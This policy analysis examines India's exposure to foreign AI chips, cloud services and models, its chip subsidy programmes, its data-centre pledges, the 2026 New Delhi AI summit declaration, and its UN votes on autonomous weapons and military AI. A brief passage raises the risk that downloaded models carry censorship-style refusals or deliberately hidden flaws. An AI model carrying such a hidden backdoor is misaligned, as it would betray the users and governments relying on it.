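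Cloud services can stop almost as fast, and the order need not come from Washington. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara turned to an Indian email provider and went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A bank that had built its fraud checks around one foreign cloud would find it much harder to switch providers.

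Chip design also depends on software whose export the US government can restrict. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers to stop selling to China, then lifted the restriction in early July. India has never faced such an order, but its chip programme gives students and start-ups the same kind of software.

A ban on AI chips would do damage more slowly. The GPUs already in India would keep working, probably for four to six years, and the ban would first affect projects that needed more of them. The American rule of January 2025, for example, would have capped India's purchases of new chips. A chip factory is more exposed than a data centre because its machines need constant servicing. When the United States tightened its rules on China in October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of some Chinese factories within days.

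India is least exposed in electricity. It generates most of its power from coal and mines most of that coal itself, but the solar panels and batteries that data-centre owners promise to add rely heavily on Chinese parts.

### The chips India will make

India has been subsidising chip factories since 2021, and on 15 July 2026 the cabinet approved a second and larger programme, Semicon 2.0. Its budget is ₹1,27,500 crore, or about $13.23 billion according to w.media's *India approves US$ 13.23 billion for Semicon 2.0 scheme* (2026), which is twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. The official release, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, divides the work into chip design, machines and materials, new factories, packaging, research and training. The government expects the programme to attract about ₹4,00,000 crore of investment, according to ThePrint's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh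 crore for Semicon Mission 2.0* (2026).

The first programme approved 12 plants. Nine are for packaging, the wiring of finished chips and sealing of them in protective cases. One will make ordinary silicon chips, and another will use silicon carbide, which suits high-voltage uses such as electric cars. The last will make tiny gallium-nitride lights for screens. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves two more semiconductor manufacturing units* describes this as a first for India on a commercial scale. Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026) reports that five of the 12 plants were in commercial production by September 2026, up from three in July.

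None of the chip plants approved in India will make AI accelerators, the chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that train and run large models. The government's release lists the customers as makers of consumer appliances, industrial electronics, cars, power equipment, telecommunications and aerospace products. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer, denser chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 with a 4-nanometre-class process. India's one silicon factory, which the Tata group is building at Dholera in Gujarat, will make chips of 28 to 110 nanometres.

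Dholera will also start at the older end of that range. Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, called this a step down from the 28 nanometres that Tata had publicly promised. A company spokesperson responded that Tata had always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nanometres and add 28 later, according to 凤凰网科技's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. That is hard to reconcile with Tata's annual report, which said the group had chosen 28 nanometres as its starting point. According to the Chinese account, the factory will cost $10.7 billion, half of it from the state, and Tata once hoped to begin commercial production by the end of 2026.

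The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, now expects the Dholera plant to produce its first wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips, in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). Even then, the plant will depend on foreign companies. Its manufacturing technology comes from PSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, and Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Kelington to advance development of Dholera Fab* (2026) reports that Kelington, a Malaysian engineering company, will help install critical systems.

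India is further ahead in chip design than in manufacturing. PIB's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026) says that 75 institutions had completed designs for 211 chips by April 2026 and that factories had made seven of them, some with processes as advanced as 12 nanometres. India has no factory that can work at 12 nanometres, so a foreign one must have made the 12-nanometre chips.

Semicon 2.0 is still worth having because Dholera could protect India from another shortage of cheap, older chips like the one that stopped car factories around the world in 2021. But it is neither meant nor able to keep an Indian language model running if GPU supplies stop.

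### Data centres pledged and built

Companies have announced far more data-centre capacity than they have built. At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, Vaishnaw forecast more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists the pledges behind the forecast, including $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries and $100 billion by 2035 from the Adani Group. If both companies spread their spending evenly, they would invest about $50 billion in the first two years, leaving about $150 billion to come from others.

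The foreign pledges were smaller. Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to India in 2025, the investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million investment in the Indian cloud company Neysa, and the chipmaker AMD planned up to 200 megawatts of AI capacity with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). At the state level, Andhra Pradesh's chief minister told a conference in November that the state had attracted investment proposals of ₹32.49 lakh crore (about $337 billion) since June 2024, as Aruna reported in *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028* (2026). The total covers proposals of every kind.

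India's Press Information Bureau puts the country's installed data-centre capacity at about 1,575 megawatts, four times the 2020 figure. That total covers every kind of computing, from bank records to streaming video, not just AI.

Google's data-centre project at Visakhapatnam, a port in Andhra Pradesh, is the largest by a foreign company. According to Dhruvaraj's *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (2026), Google plans to spend $15 billion on three campuses and on undersea cables to South-East Asia, Australia and Europe, with the first phase due in 2028. The chief minister has picked Independence Day, 15 August 2028, for the opening. In October 2026 excavators were still clearing farms and forest from the 600-acre site. Local campaigners want a halt to new data centres until independent experts have studied the effects on water, power and jobs, according to *Google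 faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Electricity may be harder to supply than land. The same report mentions that the state plans six nuclear plants of 1.2 gigawatts each as demand rises. Together they would produce almost as much as all of India's present reactors, and India has yet to order a foreign reactor under its new nuclear law. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) reported that Google and the state added plans in December to assemble AI hardware locally. Assembly would bring jobs and some skills, but the chips would still come from abroad.

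When the centre opens, Google will control what runs in it, even though it is in India. The machines will serve Search, Gemini, Maps and YouTube as well as outside cloud customers. Indian officials can tax and inspect the site and require companies to keep some data in the country, but they cannot make Google offer a model to Indians if Washington forbids it. The June order, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Because it depended on the user's nationality, hosting the model in Visakhapatnam would not have given Indians access. Storing data in India does not fully protect it either, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

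### The Emirati supercomputer

India has tried to get better terms from the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to set up an AI supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras, an Abu Dhabi university and C-DAC, the Indian government's computing research centre. G42 and the Indian government settled the commercial terms during Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi in May. The machine, Condor Galaxy India, will have 64 Cerebras systems with a combined peak of 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations a second.

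Eight exaflops is more than 100 times the 68 petaflops (0.068 exaflops) of the state's 40 existing supercomputers, which Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) reported in October. But the two numbers probably measure different things, because scientific computers are usually rated on very precise arithmetic and AI machines on faster, less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip is a better comparison. By the makers' own peak figures, 8 exaflops is about the combined speed of 4,000 H100s, close to the number that the IndiaAI Mission assigned to Sarvam alone.

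India got good terms on data but weaker ones on control. The machine will sit in India under Indian governance rules, and all its data will remain within Indian jurisdiction, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner*. But GDN Online reported that G42, in partnership with C-DAC, will install, operate and maintain the system. Joshi adds that G42 is offering governments a network of facilities that it builds, owns and operates, and that India was the first to sign up.

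Ghosh (2026), in *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*, treats the agreement as a challenge to the big American companies. It may take some business from Amazon or Microsoft, but it does not reduce Washington's power over India's supply, because Cerebras is American too and G42 depends on American goodwill. In Joshi's account, the Biden administration put export restrictions on the Emirates in 2023 over their ties to Chinese technology companies, and the Emirates then cut back on Chinese technology. The agreement gives India another source of money but leaves it reliant on American chips. India does not have the supercomputer yet. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy 8 exaflop AI supercomputer in India* noted that the February announcement gave no timetable, and the May terms described by GDN Online did not include one either.

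### French and Chinese alternatives

France offers India a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. Its main AI company, Mistral, publishes some models for download, and Sarvam built an early model on one of them. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the February summit that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", an argument that favours his own company. According to Kapoor's *National Security vs AI Access* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron said in June that the two countries were exploring closer cooperation on AI. But Mistral also trains on Nvidia's chips, so France could help India much more if the United States cut off its models than if it cut off chips.

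Chinese open-weight models are more capable, and India has been willing to use them despite its disputes with Beijing. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Indian cloud companies soon offered them. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office computers. The two decisions are consistent because DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to China, while a downloaded copy of the model can run in Mumbai without connecting to DeepSeek. R1's licence lets anyone use or change the model.

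A downloaded model still carries risks. DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. Developers can retrain a model to remove that kind of refusal, but a deliberately hidden flaw would be harder to find. Beijing could also tell its companies to stop publishing their best models, which would leave Indian users with ageing copies.

India is much stricter about Chinese companies and equipment. Since April 2020 investors from countries that share a land border with India have needed government approval, a rule clearly aimed at China. After the Ladakh clash that June, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, then hundreds more. Rules on "trusted sources" have kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks, and Chinese power equipment needs prior permission and security tests. India began easing some of these limits in 2025, for example by speeding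 up visas for Chinese technicians because its electronics factories needed them.

These limits protect India from Chinese spying and sabotage but leave it more dependent on the United States. Huawei makes the best-known alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, but India could hardly fill a public data centre with them after excluding the company from its phone networks. In May 2025 the US government warned that using those chips could breach American export rules. China would be an uncertain supplier anyway. In mid-2025 Foxconn sent hundreds of Chinese engineers home from its iPhone factories in India, reportedly because the Chinese government wanted to slow the transfer of skills.

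India has a fairly good range of suppliers for AI models but a poor one for chips. A user who lost access to Claude or Gemini could switch to French, Chinese or Indian models, though all of them are weaker. Most of the companies that sell alternatives to Nvidia's chips are American or need American permission to sell them.

### What could India withhold?

China demonstrated counter-leverage in April 2025, when it restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers need and few other countries produce. Within two months, some car factories abroad had stopped work. As part of the truce that followed, the United States allowed chip-design software back into China. The magnets worked as a threat because the United States needed them quickly, could not soon replace them, and would suffer more than China from a cutoff.

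India's market fails most of that test. It is large, and Nolan reports that it had become Anthropic's second-largest by February 2026. But Indian users bring in less money than one would expect from their number, and in November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of one of its paid plans. India has tried closing its market once before. When it banned TikTok in 2020, the app had about 200 million Indian users, more than in any other foreign country. TikTok's owner lost a great deal of business, American companies picked up the users, and China did not change its position on the border. India has mostly traded market access away in its dealings with Washington. It scrapped its 6 per cent tax on foreign companies' online advertising in April 2025 while trying to avoid American tariffs.

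Withholding Indian data would be a weaker threat still. A 2023 law lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to named countries, and AI companies want recordings of Indian languages. Without these recordings, foreign models would get worse at Bhojpuri and Tamil, which would mainly harm Indians. The models would be just as good at programming or weapons research, the abilities that might make a state dominant.

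India's engineers give it more leverage. By the usual estimate, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India, many of them for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Shutting those companies' Indian offices would delay new American chips, probably within months. But it would also destroy some of India's best jobs and the main place Indians learn chip design, and the companies would rebuild elsewhere. India cannot recall the Indian researchers who already work in American laboratories, and the US government does not act as if it fears losing them. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the work permits that mostly go to Indians.

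Indian services firms such as TCS and Infosys could do the quickest damage to the United States, because they maintain software for American banks, insurers and retailers. If they all stopped work, their American clients would notice within hours. But these firms earn more than half of their export income in the United States, and a stoppage would destroy their customers' trust. The threat would also weaken as AI improved, since a state with much better AI than anyone else could use it to maintain the software.

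Medicines, though unrelated to AI, are the only Indian export that offers leverage close to what China has with magnets. Indian companies supply the medicines for about four in ten American prescriptions. If India stopped these exports, patients would suffer quickly, and the lost supply would be hard to replace within a year. But stopping them would also ruin one of India's most successful industries and its reputation as a supplier to poor countries, so Washington could reasonably doubt that India would do it.

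India has more influence over companies than over the American government. A company that stands to lose its second-largest market has a reason to lobby against a ban, and Google will have another once it has built its $15 billion campuses in India. Lobbying might help end a short or careless restriction, but it would help much less if American officials had decided that keeping the technology at home was a matter of national security.

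### How much control is enough?

Joshi thinks complete AI sovereignty is out of reach for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government builds what it can, hosts the rest under its own rules, and finds partners so that no supplier can dictate terms. She considers the Emirati supercomputer a promising example, but her account of the Emirates also shows the limits of this approach. They had money, data centres, and both American and Chinese suppliers, yet they still had to give up much of their Chinese technology when Washington objected. They now have reliable access to American technology partly because they sided with the United States.

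Aneja puts less weight on owning equipment. Almost all of India's specialised AI products are built on models from a few American laboratories, she writes, and this becomes a problem only when India cannot negotiate the terms. She would use the state's buying power by having agencies buy only systems that independent testers had checked in Indian languages and in the places where people would use them. Agencies would also keep checking the riskiest systems afterwards. But in a review she cites of 445 tests of language models, only 16 per cent used rigorous methods to compare models.

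Her proposal is cheap and would be useful even if nobody cut India off. It gives India power over a seller who wants the contract, but not over a government that has forbidden the sale. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic was willing to serve its Indian customers but was not allowed to.

American officials propose their own version of partial control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the February summit that self-containment was unrealistic but that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable". He meant that countries should build on American technology. He may well be right about self-containment, although he was also trying to sell that technology.

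The June order strengthened the opposite case. Major General Dilawar Singh (2026), in *The Anthropic Suspension*, argued for heavy investment in Indian AI and technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reported proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, reported that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled infrastructure. But Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models* named Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran among those who still preferred to concentrate on applications rather than build an Indian frontier model. Chandrasekaran chairs the Tata group, which is building India's first large chip factory.

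A state that controls the best models and the chips can withdraw both, and no hosting agreement would prevent it. Advocates of building the full set of technologies in India are right about this danger, but their remedy would take too long and cost too much. Even $5 billion a year, four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget, is only about an eighth of what TSMC spent on plant and equipment in 2025 (about $41 billion). If everything goes well, India will be making 90-nanometre chips in 2028. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in 2025 and will have more advanced chips by then.

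Partial control would be enough to withstand a ban that covered one company or lasted a few weeks. To get through a longer one, India would need spare GPUs on its own soil, tested copies of the best open-weight models, and Indian staff who could run both without help from the makers. These preparations are affordable and would resemble the fuel reserve in the 2008 nuclear agreement. Unlike uranium, which keeps indefinitely, a GPU is out of date in about five years, so India would have to keep buying replacements from the country that might cut it off.

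## The 2026 AI Impact Summit and India's record on binding AI rules

An international agreement on access to AI could, in principle, protect India from a cut-off where its own chips and models cannot. India had a chance to write one in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Ninety-one countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the resulting declaration, but it is not binding. India's votes at the United Nations on autonomous weapons and military AI help show whether it avoids binding rules in general or only those that give it a lower status than other countries.

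### From catastrophic risk to access

New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including India, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, 16 AI companies promised to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Both meetings treated AI largely as a danger that a few governments and companies had to manage.

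The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025, which Modi and Macron co-chaired. The French put more weight on investment, jobs and public uses of AI, and the American vice president, J. D. Vance, complained of "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries and organisations signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The agenda was therefore already changing when India took over as host, although India had helped to change it as co-chair.

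India moved the summits' focus further, towards spreading AI and using it for development. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended, contrasts the closed meeting at Bletchley with the 300,000 people India let in, many of them young engineers. S. Krishnan of the electronics and information technology ministry said India had opened the summit to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings attributes the new emphasis to a fear, common in poorer countries, that high costs, regulation or unsuitable products will shut them out of AI. India shares that fear and also has software companies that want to sell to those countries.

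The programme still covered safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, and several panels discussed how to test models too capable for existing tests. But the AI companies made much weaker promises than they had in Seoul, and none promised to hold back a dangerous model. They agreed to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes, to help develop tests in under-represented languages. Better tests in languages such as Tamil or Swahili would be useful.

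### What the declaration contains

The final text of the 2026 AI Impact Summit is under a thousand words. It has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras", and each comes with at least one voluntary project or document.

| Pillar | What comes with it | What endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to the basic resources for AI | "Take note" of it |
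| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for others to copy | "Take note" of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice | "Recognize" its development |
| Science | A network of research institutions | "Take note" of it |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging practical knowledge | "Take note" of its development |
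| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce policy | "Take note" of them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a guide on energy-efficient AI | "Recognize" the principles and "take note" of the guide |

In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of a document is neither to approve nor to reject it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

The passage on AI resources matters most to India. Its endorsers recognise the importance of making those resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". That includes building AI as well as buying it, which is a broader aim than some exporters would choose. But no government promises to supply chips or models, or not to withhold them. The accompanying charter promotes access "while respecting national laws", which include export controls.

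Sovereignty comes up once, in a promise to work towards a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". This wording protects India's AI policy from outside interference, but it equally protects Washington's right to decide who may use American models.

The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "governance" or "human rights". Its closest equivalent to the Bletchley warning is a remark that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. It does not mention military uses or the concentration of AI in a few companies, which the Paris statement said governments should avoid.

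The Council of the EU circulated a revised draft on 10 February (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), nine days before the declaration's date. It is almost word for word the same as the final text, including the repeated "voluntary", so India did not lose stronger language in last-minute bargaining at the summit. Earlier drafts may have been more ambitious, but by 10 February India had settled for a text that nearly anyone could accept.

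### Counting the endorsers

The number of endorsers varies between accounts because governments kept joining. On 21 February, the state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) reported 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances small farmers. The copy of the declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists one more country, for a total of 89. By the second half of March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) was reporting 91. *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a notice from the ministry's e-governance division, NeGD, confirms that the total rose after the summit. A report of "91 countries" is slightly wrong because the figure includes the organisations.

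The list of 89 includes adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, as well as all 27 members of the European Union. Pakistan, South Africa and Nigeria are missing. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on the list, which is few for a declaration about bringing AI to the countries that have the least of it.

### Why Washington endorsed it

The Trump administration had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier and still opposed international regulation. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that Washington could endorse the New Delhi declaration because its frameworks were voluntary and non-binding. The Paris statement was also non-binding, but it called for coordination in international governance, and the New Delhi text omits that call.

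American conduct at the UN supports this explanation. On 12 February, a week before the declaration, the General Assembly appointed the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Three months earlier, American diplomats had opposed a resolution on military AI whose main practical effect was to arrange three days of talks. They said it risked "creating a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Neither the panel nor the talks could bind anybody. The administration seems to object to any permanent body or process that might later produce rules, and the New Delhi declaration created no such body or process.

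The declaration also suited American exporters, who will sell more AI if more countries adopt it. The US administration used the summit to promote new export financing, a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps to help foreign users install American systems, and a scheme to include partner countries' leading AI firms in American export packages. India's language about access fit well with Washington's sales policy, and India joined Pax Silica at the same summit.

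### Success, trade fair or setback for safety

The Indian government called the declaration evidence of a "broad-based global consensus". The summit was a diplomatic success. India persuaded the United States and China to endorse the same text on AI, which France had not managed, and attracted very large investment pledges. It also strengthened its claim to speak for poorer countries without offending any rich ones.

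Brookings was friendly to India's approach but judged the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". The government's own list of achievements somewhat supports this judgment. It includes a Guinness World Record set when 250,946 people pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly.

The declaration's language about access did not prevent Washington from banning foreign use of two Anthropic models in June, less than four months later. Washington had made no promise of access. India could not have obtained a binding guarantee from this American administration, but it could have asked for a smaller commitment, such as advance notice of a cut-off or a grace period for existing customers. The draft of 10 February contains no such request.

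The summit was also a setback for people worried about catastrophic risks. The series had been one of the few places where American, Chinese and European officials discussed those risks with the companies creating them, and India let the subject drop out of the final text. The loss was limited, since the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul were also voluntary and the Paris summit had already pushed safety aside. Brookings found that safety work continued in New Delhi in the practical form of tests and standards. But a technical panel cannot commit a government to anything, and India had signed a text in 2023 that named the danger plainly. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could bring the subject back.

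### India's votes on autonomous weapons

A voluntary declaration cannot show how India would treat a binding rule. India's votes on lethal autonomous weapons are better evidence because many governments want a treaty on these weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. India has been prominent in these talks, and its ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Impatient governments therefore took the subject to the General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough. Its resolutions are not binding, but they can start the process that leads to a treaty.

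| Year | Resolution | For, against, abstaining | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152, 4, 11 | Against | For |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained | For |
| 2024 | Military AI | 159, 2, 5 | For | For |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | For | Against |
| 2025 | Military AI | 167, 5, 5 | For | Against |

The 2023 resolution did little more than ask the Secretary-General to collect opinions and write a report. India opposed it alongside Belarus, Mali and Russia, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Russia objected that the resolution would move the subject out of Geneva. American diplomats did not want a parallel process either, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), but they voted for the resolution and said the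 report could help the Geneva group. India could have done the same and still preferred Geneva, so its vote against the resolution was a stronger protest than that preference required.

India softened its vote the following year, when the resolution passed by a wide margin (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). It gave its reasons in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024). India called Geneva the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives" and said that parallel talks would waste effort. It wanted governments to agree first on what an autonomous weapon is. It also voted against a paragraph on human rights law and international criminal law, which it said were outside the committee's remit.

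In 2025 India voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, 2025). The text had changed, and the Assembly now called on the Geneva group to finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). India still abstained on the reference to human rights law, as did only eight other states in committee, where none voted against it (Reaching Critical Will, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, 2025).

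Over these two years, India went from opposing the resolution to supporting it, while the United States went from supporting it to opposing it. This makes it hard to explain India's votes as a way of pleasing the Americans. A sceptic could answer that India risked little by supporting the resolution, because a treaty was less likely once the United States had joined Russia in opposing it. Both explanations may be partly right, but the change in the text matches what India had asked for.

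India probably prefers Geneva more for its consensus rule than for its expertise. After India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva in 1996, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it over India's opposition. That experience gives India good reason to keep a weapons treaty in a forum where it cannot be outvoted.

At the Geneva talks in September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This partly met India's demand for a definition. On 21 November the convention's 128 parties, including India, agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument", which need not be legally binding. The conference president told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian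 Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). India could have blocked the November decision but let it pass, though it has not committed itself to a treaty.

### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Armies also use AI for tasks such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies and suggesting targets. India has not endorsed the main voluntary declarations on these uses. It did not join the 2023 American declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 countries endorsed. It also did not endorse the texts from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) conferences in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. At A Coruña, 35 of the about 85 governments present endorsed the text, and the United States and China also declined.

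India could have signed all four without taking on any legal obligation, so a dislike of binding rules doesn't explain why it didn't. It may have been wary because voluntary principles sometimes become the basis for law. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM conferences, have since taken the subject to the UN, where India has worked with them and voted for their resolutions in 2024 and 2025. India also co-sponsored the UN's informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, and its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. India seems to prefer a process open to every state over a text written by a smaller group, even when the same countries lead both.

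India's support comes with two conditions. First, India accepts that the laws of war apply to military AI but rejects any duty under human rights law in armed conflict, as its Permanent Mission to the UN stated in *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures* (2025). India has long-running insurgencies at home and may want to limit outside scrutiny of its forces. Second, in a statement to the Security Council, the mission backed efforts to "appropriately regulate" military AI but warned against stigmatising technologies and said that access for development "must not be restricted". It also mentioned India's framework for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy enough for its armed forces.

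In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those voting against, but India was not. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) compares the resolution with India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament and finds that both put human judgement at the centre of nuclear decisions. This agreement does not extend to verification, since India has never let outsiders inspect its nuclear command.

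### The UN panel and dialogue

For civilian AI, India has supported the two bodies that the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks. The other is an annual dialogue among governments, companies and researchers, which is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, sits on the panel. Gill, who once chaired the weapons talks for India, is now the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, a post in which he does not work for India.

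Both bodies suit India well because every country can take part on the same terms, and neither body deals with military matters or can issue orders. The panel must avoid prescribing policy, and the dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs. India's support therefore shows that, unlike the United States, it accepts a UN role in AI, but not whether it would accept UN inspections of data centres in India.

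### Rules at home

India has taken a similarly light approach to its own AI companies, after one early mistake. In March 2024 the electronics ministry told internet platforms to get government permission before offering untested AI models to Indians. Start-ups protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

In November 2025 the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which a committee under Ravindran had drafted. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The committee saw no need yet for a separate AI law, because existing laws on information technology, personal data, consumer protection and crime covered most harms. It recommended filling gaps as they appeared, recording AI accidents in a national database, and setting up a group of officials to coordinate policy, with advice from experts and India's AI Safety Institute.

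India has been quicker to regulate online content. Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit, require platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, video and sound. They also cut the time for removing unlawful material after an official order from 36 hours to three. The rules are binding on American and Indian companies alike. By August 2026 the government was also considering an AI law, nine months after concluding in its own guidelines that one was unnecessary.

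The domestic record therefore shows no general dislike of binding AI rules. India imposes them when it thinks the harm is serious and it can write the terms itself. A national law does not reduce India's autonomy, however, and could even increase its bargaining power by giving foreign companies concessions to seek.

### Equal rules and unequal ones

India has long objected to the NPT's two classes of state, and it still refuses to join. In October 2025, it responded to a call for countries outside the NPT to join by citing the principle that treaties bind only those who freely consent (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India’s Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING) NUCLEAR WEAPONS Cluster*, 2025). If inequality were India's only objection, it would accept binding rules that treated all states alike.

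India sometimes accepts binding international rules, as with the ban on chemical weapons. In space, where it is a growing power, it also wants stronger international law to prevent weapons "without exceptions", according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting) Outer Space Cluster* (2025).

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is the clearest counterexample. It applies equally to every member, but India has not joined. India says that states with long borders have legitimate defensive uses for mines and that giving them up will be easier once there is an effective and affordable substitute. India also remains outside the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for weapons exports, and keeps it "under review" in light of its defence and foreign policy interests. India wants to keep the weapons or its freedom of action, and does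 not now claim that either treaty ranks it below other states.

India also accepts unequal terms when membership is worth enough. It was a founding member of the United Nations, whose charter gives five states a permanent veto, and has sought a permanent seat of its own for decades. Its attitude to export controls has changed in a similar way. In 2024 it abstained on a Chinese-sponsored resolution about cooperation in the peaceful use of technology, a cause it might once have led. *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures* (2024), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, still acknowledged how much such cooperation helps developing countries. China uses the resolution to criticise the groups of states that control sensitive exports. India has joined three of those groups since 2016, which probably made it less willing to condemn them.

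India's objections to AI rules so far resemble its position on landmines more than its position on the NPT. When explaining its position on autonomous weapons, India asked for a forum that works by consensus, a definition and room for military necessity, but did not complain of discrimination. These reasons could be tactical, as some of its reasons for refusing the NPT were. Historians know about those earlier tactics only because the 1968 papers are now public, and no comparable record exists for AI.

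India might therefore still not sign a treaty on autonomous weapons that bound all its members equally, particularly if China or Pakistan stayed out. It would be more likely to accept one that banned a few uses it does not need and let each country decide on the rest. Its record also suggests it would accept reporting duties or shared safety tests for frontier models if they applied equally to American and Chinese laboratories, since Indian companies have little at the frontier to give up.

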